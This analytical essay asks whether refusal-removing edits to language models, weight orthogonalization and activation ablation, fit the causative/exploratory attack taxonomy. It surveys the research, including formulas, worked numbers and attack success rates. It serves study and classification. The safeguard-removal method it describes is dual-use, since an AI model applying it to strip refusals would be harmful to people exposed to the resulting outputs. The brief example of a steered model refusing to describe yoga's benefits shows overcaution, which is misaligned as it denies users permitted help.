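# Weight orthogonalization and activation ablation: are direct edits to a language model causative attacks, exploratory attacks or neither?

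## Background: how attacks on machine learning were divided into causative and exploratory

Weight orthogonalization and activation ablation change how a language model behaves by editing the numbers inside it. Both became known as ways to make a chat model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without retraining it or writing a clever prompt. Since 2006, researchers in computer security have divided attacks on machine learning into causative attacks, which work through the data a system learns from, and exploratory attacks, which leave the learning alone and look for weaknesses in the finished system. The edits are hard to classify this way because they change the finished system without teaching it anything new.

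### Weights, activations and trained refusal

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. It takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay the same for every user and every text. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. If the model were a spreadsheet, the weights would be the constants in the formulas, and the activations would be the values that fill the cells once someone enters the day's figures.

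Training sets a model's weights. The model makes a prediction about an example, an algorithm works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error (this is the gradient), and the weights move a little in that direction. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a smaller, more specialised set of examples. People then use the model by querying it, which means sending a prompt and receiving a response. A query produces activations but doesn't change the weights. Some developers allow only queries, while others publish the weights, so anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can read and change every weight.

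Developers fine-tune chat models to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, for instance by rewarding responses that human raters prefer and penalising those they do not. Two ways to get around this were already well known: writing a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past the safeguards, and fine-tuning the model again until it stopped refusing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described another way, which was to edit the model directly.

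The activations at any point in a model form a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference, which gave them a direction in that space. When they removed the component along this direction from the activations while the model ran (activation ablation), the model largely stopped refusing. Changing the weights once so that no layer could write along the direction (weight orthogonalization) had the same effect. They tested 13 open-weight chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the unedited models refused. The procedure uses no gradients and needs no examples of harmful answers. Adding the direction to the activations made models refuse harmless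 instructions. One model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Other researchers have since found the effect in a quite different design, though "a single direction" now looks too simple. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the direction cut refusal of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes a text through the same layers several times. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts and found that many of them pointed in clearly different ways. Erasing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on other kinds of requests, such as those that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal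 Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more, erasing one direction was not enough even for harmful requests, and success rose as more directions were erased. This hardly matters for classification, because erasing several directions is the same kind of act as erasing one.

### The three axes

A group at Berkeley that worked on spam filters and intrusion detectors, the programs that watch network traffic for break-ins, first divided attacks into causative and exploratory. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the scheme. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gave it a formal structure, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) restated it with one addition.

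In all of them, a defender wants to separate harmful input from benign input. The defender chooses a learning procedure, $H$, which produces a classifier, $f$, from a particular set of training data. The classifier then labels new messages or new traffic as harmful or benign. $H$ and $f$ are easy to confuse because "the spam filter" can mean either in everyday speech.

The taxonomy classifies attacks along three axes. The security violation axis describes what goes wrong. In an integrity attack, the filter lets harmful input through as a false negative. In an availability attack, the filter blocks so much benign input that it becomes unusable. Huang and colleagues added privacy attacks, in which the attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks, which aim at one or a few messages, to indiscriminate attacks, where any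 message in a broad class will do.

The 2010 paper illustrates both of these axes with SpamBayes, a real spam filter that scores each word by how often it appeared in spam and in ordinary mail. Barreno and colleagues sent it messages that contained a whole dictionary. Once SpamBayes had trained on these as spam, it counted ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail, which makes this an indiscriminate availability attack. Even the weakest of their three versions, which used the word list of an English spelling checker, produced a false positive rate of 10%, enough in their view to make a filter unusable. In the targeted variant, the attacker guesses the words of one particular email, such as a competitor's order, and sends spam that contains them.

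Removing a model's refusals is easy to classify on these two axes. If refusal is treated as a verdict of "harmful", then a harmful request that the model answers is a false negative, and an edit that works across harmful requests in general is an indiscriminate integrity attack. Adding the refusal direction, as in the yoga example, resembles an availability attack. The comparison is loose, because the 2010 paper covers only classifiers with two possible outputs and a chat model writes prose. The edits are harder to classify on the remaining axis, influence.

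Influence concerns what the attacker can affect, and the 2010 paper illustrates it with two invented spammers. The causative spammer exploits the regular retraining of the victim's filter on new mail. He plans to advertise watches with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, he sends harmless messages with the same words in another order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot distinguish the two. It trains on the harmless version, learns to treat these words together as harmless, and lets the advertisement through. The plan fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign.

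The exploratory spammer leaves the filter as it is and rewrites his advertisement, swapping common spam words for rarer synonyms or altering the headers, until the filter no longer detects it. Knowing which versions were delivered helps him do this. But an advertisement disguised well enough to pass may sell less.

### Wordings that agree for spam and diverge elsewhere

The Berkeley papers describe the influence axis several times, in slightly different words.

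| Source | Causative attacks | Exploratory attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | "alter the training process through influence over the training data" | leave the training process alone and use "other techniques", such as probing or offline analysis |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010, introduction | "alter the training process" | "exploit existing weaknesses" |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010, definition | "influence learning with control over training data" | "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training" |
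| Barreno and colleagues, 2010, gloss on the definition | the attacker can influence the data that go into the classifier | the attacker "does not influence the learned classifier" but can send it new instances |

Huang and colleagues took over the 2006 wording, without the offline analysis, and followed it a few paragraphs later with the gloss of 2010.

Every row classifies the two watch sellers the same way. The one who sends harmless mail in advance controls some of the training data, which alters the training and so changes $f$. The one who rewrites his advertisement does none of this and exploits an existing weakness. The wordings agree because an outsider can reach a spam filter only through the mail it trains on and the mail it classifies. He can change $f$ only through the training data, so "affects the data", "affects the training" and "affects the classifier" pick out the same attacks.

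The two descriptions of a causative attack in the 2010 paper no longer match when an attacker can alter training without altering the data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) discusses one such case, federated learning, in which many participants train one model together. Each participant computes a change to the model on its own data and sends it to a central server, which combines the changes. A malicious participant can send a bad change without tampering with any training examples. This alters the training process, so the attack is causative according to the paper's introduction, but it doesn't meet the definition a few pages later, which requires tampering with training data. NIST avoids the problem by listing control of training data and control of the model as separate capabilities. It also lists control of the source code, which lets an attacker change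 the training but not the data by rewriting part of the learning algorithm or a library it depends on.

The 2006 and 2010 descriptions of exploratory attacks differ over how the attacker gets at the classifier. The 2006 description includes offline analysis, so it covers an attacker who has obtained a copy of $f$ and studies it without sending it anything. In the 2010 description, the attacker submits instances and perhaps watches the decisions. Under both descriptions, the attacker leaves $f$ as the defender made it.

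A small change to the SpamBayes example makes it harder to classify. Suppose that someone gains access to the computer on which the filter runs and lowers the score for "watch" in the file of word scores. The training data are intact, and $H$ has run as the defender intended. If an exploratory attack is any attack that does "not affect training", this is one. If the exploratory attacker must also be someone who "does not influence the learned classifier", it is not, because the scores are the learned classifier and one of them has changed. It does not meet the definition of a causative attack either, because it did not involve the training data. The phrase "exploit existing weaknesses" does not settle the question, because a poorly guarded file is a weakness, but hardly one in what the filter has learned.

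The distinction between causative and exploratory attacks can be read in two ways. If it depends only on whether an attack affected training, every attack is one or the other. If it instead describes two capabilities, supplying training data and supplying inputs to a classifier the attacker cannot change, some attacks may fit neither category.

### The two games

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues also stated the distinction formally, as two games between a defender and an attacker. The exploratory game goes as follows.

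1. The defender chooses the learning procedure $H$.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ for deciding what data the finished classifier will face.
3. A training set $X$ comes from a distribution $P_T$, which the attacker does not control. (A distribution specifies how likely each possible message is to turn up.)
4. Training produces the classifier, $f = H(X)$.
5. The attacker's procedure uses what he knows of $X$ and $f$ to produce a second distribution, $P_E = A_E(X, f)$, and the evaluation data $E$ come from that.
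6. The players add up the cost, $\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$, where $x$ is a message, $y$ its true label and $f(x)$ the classifier's verdict.

By default, the paper treats the defender's cost as the attacker's gain. An integrity attacker therefore wants an $E$ full of spam that $f$ passes as ordinary mail. The spammer who uses synonyms is working on step 5. Depending on the setting, he may know both $X$ and $f$ completely, or he may have to learn about $f$ by sending it test messages, which the paper calls probing.

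In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure $A_T$ in step 2, and the training distribution in step 3 comes from $A_T$. Depending on the setting, this may let him fully control a fraction of the training examples or only slightly bias how the defender collects them. Training then runs as before, $f = H(X)$, but on data he has influenced. He still has $A_E$, so the watch seller who plans ahead uses $A_T$ for the harmless messages and $A_E$ for the advertisement.

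In step 4, $H$ outputs $f$; in step 5, the attacker may know $f$; and in step 6, $f$ produces the verdicts. The attacker never produces $f$ himself. The paper's table of notation defines $A_T$ and $A_E$ as procedures for selecting a distribution, so the attacker acts only through data. In the exploratory game, Barreno and colleagues write, the defender controls $f$ and the attacker chooses $E$. In the causative game, the attacker also influences $f$, but only through the data he supplies to $H$. Even complete knowledge of $f$ only helps him choose a better $E$.

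Repeating the game does not change this. The 2010 paper allows for several rounds, and the players remember earlier ones, but every round follows the same sequence and the classifier always comes from $H$. In 2011, Huang and colleagues merged the two games into one, in which the attacker has a training procedure and an evaluation procedure. Exploratory attacks do not use the training procedure. They say that the influence axis determines "the legal moves that each player can make", and they call the causative attacker's influence on $f$ indirect.

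Many learning methods assume that the data a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. For Barreno and colleagues, the crux of secure learning is what to do when an attacker breaks that assumption. He can do so by shifting either the training data or the evaluation data, so there is a game for each. Someone who lowers a score in the SpamBayes file shifts neither. He replaces $f$ with a different classifier between step 4 and step 6, a move that neither game includes. The filter could then let the watch advertisement through even if it received exactly the sort of mail it trained on.

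## How the two edits work and when they are the same operation

### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list begins as the token's embedding, a set of numbers that the model looks up for that token. Each layer has two parts, and each part computes something from the list and adds the result to it. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final list.

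The layers only add to the residual stream, so its value at any point is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers say that a part of the model "writes to" the stream when it adds to it. Both edits depend on the fact that if no part of the model writes along a certain direction, the sum has no component along that direction.

### Defining the refusal direction

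Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from averages of the residual stream at a given layer and token position. Let $\mu$ be the average over the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the average over the harmless ones. Dividing $\mu - \nu$ by its length gives $r$, a vector of length 1 with the same direction.

This example uses two numbers per token, though real residual streams have thousands. If the harmful average is (5, 7) and the harmless average is (2, 3), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives $r$ = (0.6, 0.8).

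This calculation yields a candidate for every layer and position, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best in tests. Removing it had to stop refusals and leave the model's behaviour on harmless instructions nearly unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusals. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes the effect of removing or adding the vector. The team warns that the vector could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. The averages alone aren't enough to tell what it represents, because the chat models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so the two groups differed in both harmfulness and refusal.

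The refusal direction also seems to exist before a model learns to refuse. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models, the versions before developers fine-tune them for conversation. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, but their activations on harmful prompts aligned with the chat model's refusal direction about as closely as the chat model's own activations did. Their activations on harmless prompts did not align with it. The team concludes that safety training used a representation the model already had.

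### The two formulas

Activation ablation changes the residual stream while the model runs:

$x' = x - r(r \cdot x)$

$x$ is the residual stream for one token. The dot product $r \cdot x$, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how much of $x$ lies along $r$. Multiplying that amount by $r$ gives the component of $x$ along $r$, which the formula subtracts from $x$. Arditi and colleagues subtracted this component at every layer and for every token.

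Weight orthogonalization changes the weights before the model runs:

$W' = W - r(r^{T}W)$

$W$ is a matrix, a table of weights that turns the input to one part of the model into the output that part writes to the stream. The term $r^{T}W$ contains the dot product of $r$ with each column of $W$. The formula removes each column's component along $r$. Every output of $W'$ is a weighted sum of its columns, so no output has a component along $r$.

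Let $r$ = (0.6, 0.8) again, let $W$ be the matrix with columns (2, 1) and (0, 5), and let the input be (1, 1). For simplicity, we assume the stream is zero before this part writes to it.

By activation ablation:

1. The unedited matrix produces one of each column, (2, 1) + (0, 5) = (2, 6).
2. The amount along $r$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.
3. The component is 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8).
4. Subtracting it leaves (2, 6) − (3.6, 4.8) = (−1.6, 1.2).

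By weight orthogonalization:

1. The first column has 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along $r$, so it becomes (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).
2. The second has 0.8 × 5 = 4 along $r$, so it becomes (0, 5) − (2.4, 3.2) = (−2.4, 1.8).
3. The edited matrix produces one of each new column, (0.8, −0.6) + (−2.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2).

Both routes end at (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along $r$, since 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.

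### Why the results match, and when they would not

The match does not depend on the numbers. Suppose that the stream $x$ has nothing along $r$ at some point, so $r \cdot x = 0$, and that the next part of the model receives the input $t$ and writes $Wt$. Activation ablation then gives

$(x + Wt) - r(r \cdot (x + Wt)) = x + Wt - r(r^{T}W)t = x + W't$

A model with the edited matrix computes exactly the right-hand side, without any direct edit to its activations. The new residual stream again has no component along $r$, so the same argument applies to each later part of the model in turn.

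The argument requires that the residual stream start with no component along $r$ and that nothing added later introduce one. Arditi and colleagues therefore say the two edits are exactly equivalent only if everything that writes to the residual stream is edited. This includes the embeddings (and the separate position embeddings some models use), the output matrices of attention and of the MLPs, and any output biases, which are fixed lists of numbers that a part of the model adds whatever its input is.

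The two edits give different results if weight orthogonalization skips the embeddings. Suppose the stream starts at (1, 0), which has a component of 0.6 along $r$, and the edited matrix from the example then writes to it. The result is (1, 0) + (−1.6, 1.2) = (−0.6, 1.2), which still has 0.6 along $r$, and later layers can read that component. Activation ablation would have given (−0.96, 0.72), which has none.

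The description in the 2024 paper leaves out layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations to keep them in a steady range. In designs where a layer rescales only the copy it reads, the stream does not change and the proof still holds. Other designs rescale a layer's output before adding it to the stream. If that stretches some entries more than others, an output with no component along $r$ can gain one. For example, doubling the first entry of (−1.6, 1.2) gives (−3.2, 1.2), which has a component of −0.96 along $r$. In these designs, an exact edit has to treat the rescaling as part of what the layer writes. Computers also round, so in practice the two forms agree to within small errors.

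When those conditions are met, any continuation of any text has the same probability under both edited models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, call the two forms "mathematically identical in effect" but note that they correspond to different threat models. Whether the attacker has changed the learned classifier, $f$, therefore depends on what $f$ means. Both edits replace $f$ with the same new function if $f$ is the function from inputs to outputs, but only orthogonalization changes $f$ if it is the stored set of weights that training produced.

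### Adding a vector changes a bias

Ablation is one kind of activation steering. Another kind adds a fixed vector $v$ to the stream, $x' = x + v$. Arditi and colleagues used this to make models refuse harmless requests, adding the difference between the averages, at its full length, at a single layer and for all tokens. They could also suppress refusal by subtracting the same vector.

This operation can also be made permanent. It adds the same numbers to the stream for every input, as a bias does, so changing the bias of the MLP just before that point has the same effect. An activation edit that someone applies only to some conversations has no equivalent change to the weights, because the weights are the same for every text.

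Subtraction and ablation affect harmless text differently. Suppose a harmful request has a component of 6 along $r$ and a harmless one has 0. Ablation removes 6 from the first and leaves the second unchanged. Subtracting 6 from both also brings the harmful request to 0, but needlessly moves the harmless one from its normal value of 0 to −6.

Arditi and colleagues measured this difference in Llama-3 8B. Both methods cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from 95% to 1%. They also used cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, to measure how well each version predicted the unedited model's answers to harmless instructions. The loss was 0.195 for the unedited model, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

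### The experiments of 2024

Counting refusals does not show how much harmful text an edited model will generate, so Arditi and colleagues scored each response in two ways. They checked it for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and they used a separate model trained to detect harmful content to classify it. The two scores sometimes disagreed. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one edited model produced a response that offered to help and then explained that there is no such evidence. Another model's response began with a refusal but then outlined what the user wanted. In Llama-3 8B, ablation nearly eliminated refusals as measured by stock phrases, and the share of responses classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

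To compare weight orthogonalization with other jailbreaks, the team used HarmBench, a public test that uses a classifier to determine whether a response carries out a harmful request. They ran models with orthogonalized weights on 159 requests, with and without the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message).

| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
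|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On the two smaller Qwen models the edit worked about as well as the strongest method in the comparison, which optimises a separate prompt for each request. On Llama-2 its success depended heavily on the system prompt. The wording of the default prompts doesn't seem to explain this difference. Llama-2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant, but giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models lowered their success rates only a little, to 75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B model. Across twelve system prompts, the success rate averaged 30.0% for the edited Llama-2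 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for the edited Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 is more responsive to system-level instructions in general, but they leave the cause open.

The Llama-2 figures suggest that a model can lose its trained refusals and still decline requests if the system prompt includes instructions to do so. An attack success rate therefore depends on the model and its prompt as well as the edit. Such instructions are a weak defence against an attacker who has the weights because, as the team points out, he can leave out the system prompt.

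The edits did little harm to general ability. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, most scores changed by a point or less. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The largest drop was from 48.1 to 41.8, in mathematics for Qwen 7B. But all thirteen models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which an unedited chat model tends to challenge. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama-3 8B disputed the premise. The orthogonalized version said there was no definitive proof and then suggested reasons why a government might hide the truth.

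Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof. They say their method for finding the direction is probably not the best and that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

### From one direction to cones of directions

Other researchers soon found more directions, and better ones. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for a direction instead of averaging activations. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A third term in the objective penalised ablation for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. The model's weights stayed frozen, so a direct edit can involve a good deal of optimisation without any training of the model.

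Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the drop in TruthfulQA scores was on average 40% smaller with the searched direction than with the averaged one. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the averaged direction and to 56.7 with the searched one. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test may therefore come from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

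Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction made by combining non-negative amounts of a few perpendicular vectors, much as mixing north and east gives every heading between them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, though this happened more slowly in larger Qwen 2.5 models. An attacker should be able to suppress refusal by removing any single direction from a five-dimensional cone, though some directions work better than others.

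Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether these directions act separately. Geometrically, removing one of two perpendicular components leaves the other unchanged, but later layers of a language model respond to the removal in complicated ways that may alter it. After they ablated one refusal direction, the activations in later layers lined up less with a second one perpendicular to it. So they set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. Several directions came close to this standard and still suppressed refusal much better than random vectors did, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the averaged direction.

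The two forms remain equivalent in all these cases. When the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the formulas subtract one component per direction. With two directions, the stream becomes $x - r_1(r_1 \cdot x) - r_2(r_2 \cdot x)$, and the same proof applies.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that removing the refusal direction does not work by changing whether the model represents a request as harmful. They studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taking activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the standard text that follows it to mark the start of the model's turn.

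The model had answered some of their harmful requests and refused some of their harmless ones. Even for these requests, the activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the standard text, they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first set of activations and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

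Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the team could not distinguish the two by refusals alone. They therefore built a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After an instruction such as "how to kill the lights in my room", they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The expected answer from an unedited model was "No". When they added the harmfulness direction, the answer tended to flip to "Certainly", as if the instruction were harmful. When they added the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

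This makes it less clear what has gone wrong when an edited model answers a harmful request. The output is a false negative, but the model may still represent the request as harmful internally. If so, the edit has stopped that assessment from controlling the reply, and "misclassification" describes only the reply. The Berkeley definitions depend only on the verdict $f(x)$, so by their standard the error is real wherever it arises. The evidence that the assessment and the reply can differ in this way comes from three fairly small models and a narrow yes-or-no task, and Zhao and colleagues mostly steered activations and did not orthogonalize weights.

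### Reasoning models

The models of 2024 had to start answering or refusing straight after the prompt. Reasoning models first work through the prompt in a long chain of thought, which can include a discussion of whether to comply. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four open-weight reasoning models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. A scoring model rated every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

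For many prompts, whether the model refused varied from one chain of thought to the next but hardly at all among answers that continued the same chain. The chain of thought thus helps to determine whether the model refuses. In one model, a small change in the chain's first sentence could change the outcome. The model complied when the chain began with the question of how someone might commit a crime, but refused when it began with the observation that someone was asking about the crime.

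Ablation still worked in these models, but less reliably. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought, and tested both on 24 prompts that all four models otherwise refused. The average compliance scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.82 with the first direction and from 0.50 to 0.89 with the second. The same model had both the lowest and the highest score. The edit also reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests more, typically by 5% to 30% of a model's score.

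The researchers take this to mean that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 2024 finding that the edit barely reduces general ability may not hold for current systems. But the evidence comes from only four models, three of which learned to reason by imitating a larger one. The researchers also used averaged directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues improved on, so a better search for directions might reduce the loss of ability.

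### Side effects outside refusal

Ability tests measure whether a model can find the right answer, so they can miss a change in its inclinations when no answer is clearly right. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (July 2026), the independent researcher Fafuła looked for such a change in models whose refusals had been removed by editing their weights, a method popularly called "abliteration". Fafuła tested two original models, one from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen3, and an edited version of each. The models predicted whether shares in 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall each week for 18 weeks. Each model made five predictions per company per week, for a total of 5,400 per model and 21,600 in all.

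All four models received the same news, analysis and instructions. The originals never refused in 10,800 predictions, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any difference was a side effect. The edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen model did so 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Before collecting the data, Fafuła had registered a prediction that the edited models would be more optimistic. The effect appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, so a rising market does not explain it. None of the models showed skill at picking shares.

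Each model also reported its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The edit raised this by 0.109 on average in Qwen and lowered it by 0.008 in Gemma, a tiny but statistically distinguishable shift. When the models had to write a sentence against their own prediction, both edited versions wrote more and used fewer words of doubt. Fafuła settled the list of doubt words only after the run and so treats that last finding as exploratory. A second registered prediction, that the original models would report very low confidence more often than the edited ones, was not confirmed, because the models hardly ever reported such low confidence.

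If the edited models are exact orthogonalizations, activation ablation along the same direction would produce the same shifts, because the two forms give the same outputs for every text. An attacker who wants only to remove refusals would then also change $f$ on texts that have nothing to do with refusal, whichever form he chose. But both edited models came from one publisher, whose exact procedure is not fully public, so some of the shift may come from other changes. The study is also a draft based on one task in one language, Polish. Its earlier problems are another reason for caution. A pilot appeared to show that editing removed doubt, but its two versions had been compressed in different ways, and the result did not hold up in the cleaner comparison. In the main study, Fafuła found that an outdated formatting file had garbled the instructions to the edited Gemma model, and repeated all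 5,400 of its predictions.

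## The view that direct edits are causative attacks

The simplest argument for calling direct edits causative is that the classifier in use is no longer the one the defender trained. In the two games in Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper, only the causative attacker has any influence on the classifier $f$. Their exploratory spammer rewrites his advertisement "without direct influence over the classifier itself". Someone who orthogonalizes a model's weights has more direct influence than any attacker who poisons training data, because he decides exactly what the new weights will be.

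The scoring of the games supports this reading. The games are scored only on the classifier $f$ and the evaluation data $E$, so an attacker who wants more errors has to change one or the other. The spammer who uses synonyms changes $E$ and has to disguise every advertisement. A harmful request to an orthogonalized model needs no disguise, because the attacker has already changed $f$. If changing $E$ makes an attack exploratory, changing $f$ seems to make it causative.

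A weight edit also lasts, as poisoning does. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who plans to flood part of a network with traffic, and a detector that learns each week what normal traffic looks like. During a training week, the attacker adds traffic along the route he plans to flood. When this raised the average traffic on the network's links by 10%, the share of later floods that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%. The attacker can stop adding traffic before he launches the flood, because the detector has already been trained on it. Orthogonalization is likewise done once and then affects every request sent to that copy of the model. It also removes something the model learned in training, as poisoned examples might have done.

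A saboteur could slip examples of compliance into a chat model's safety training, or someone could orthogonalize the model's weights after training had gone as planned. Poisoning is unlikely to produce exactly the same weights as an edit, but if it did, the two models would answer every request in the same way. Anyone who cares about what the models do has little reason to put the two attacks in different categories.

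### Surveys that group weight changes with training

Two recent classifications of attacks on language models group changes to the weights with attacks on training. Both sort attacks by stage, and neither uses the word "causative" for the training stage.

Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, survey jailbreaks of language models, of models that also take images or sound, and of agents, which are models that can act through software tools. They say that attacks in the training stage require tampering with the training data or the model's parameters (its weights), while attacks at inference, when people use the model, generally rely on crafted inputs and leave the parameters alone. They thus separate the two kinds by what the attacker has to change. They list poisoned examples and direct changes to the parameters as two ways to create backdoors, which are hidden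 triggers that make a model misbehave. This grouping comes close to classifying attacks by their effect on $f$.

However, the survey is weak evidence about refusal edits. Mao and colleagues do not mention them in their chapter on attack methods, and they define tampering as interference during training, but orthogonalization happens after training. They also apply the stages loosely. One of the three works they cite for tampering during training is a paper by Bailey and colleagues, which they later describe as using images to hijack models during inference.

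*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, May 2026) sorts attacks from 932 papers to see which kinds the standard benchmarks cover. Its audit is limited to attacks made through a model's input interface, without access to its weights or training. The paper lists "weight manipulation" with data poisoning and backdoors as training-phase attacks, and excludes all three on the ground that they require a fundamentally different threat model. This distinction is based on access, so it separates someone who can edit weights from someone who can only type prompts, but it doesn't show that editing weights resembles poisoning data. The paper might group the two only because both fall outside its audit.

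In an appendix, Iyer and colleagues nevertheless class activation steering and the ablation of refusal directions as inference-time attacks, because attackers perform them while the model runs. They acknowledge a "scope tension", since both require access to the model's internals. Their scheme thus puts weight orthogonalization in the training phase and activation ablation in the inference phase, even though the two can give identical outputs. They do not classify weight edits consistently, however, because their discussion of gaps in the benchmarks counts "single weight-space interventions" that disable safety training among the inference-time attacks on model internals.

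### The argument in steps

Neither team argues that direct edits are causative in the Berkeley sense. The argument would run as follows.

1. An attack is causative if it gives the attacker influence over the learned classifier, $f$.
2. An attacker who makes a direct edit replaces $f$ with a classifier of his own choosing.
3. Direct edits are therefore causative.

The second step, that weight edits influence $f$, is hard to deny, so the argument depends on the first, that any attack that influences $f$ is causative. The 2010 paper supports the converse, that causative attackers influence $f$. The first step is also true within the two games, because supplying training data is the only way to influence $f$ in them. But neither game includes weight edits. Applying the first step to them requires defining "causative" by the effect on $f$, whereas the 2010 paper defines it by control over training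 data.

One could avoid the first step by elimination, but only if every attack is either causative or exploratory. On that assumption, the edit must be causative, because the editor influences the learned classifier and an exploratory attacker does not. Barreno and colleagues do not claim that every attack is one or the other, and their statement that their three axes give "at least eight distinct classes" of attack leaves room for more.

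### The missing training data

One objection is that the definition refers to training data, and the editor controls none. $H$ has already produced the $f$ the developer intended, from data the editor never touched. Looser wordings that leave out the word "data" still require an effect on training. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues wrote that the causative attacker has "some measure of control over the training of the learner", which someone who edits a finished model lacks. Counting direct edits as causative because of their effect therefore requires dropping both data and training from the definition.

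Retraining would also distinguish the two identical models. If the developer ran $H$ again on the same data, the saboteur's examples would cause the same fault again, but a fault introduced by editing the model after training would be gone.

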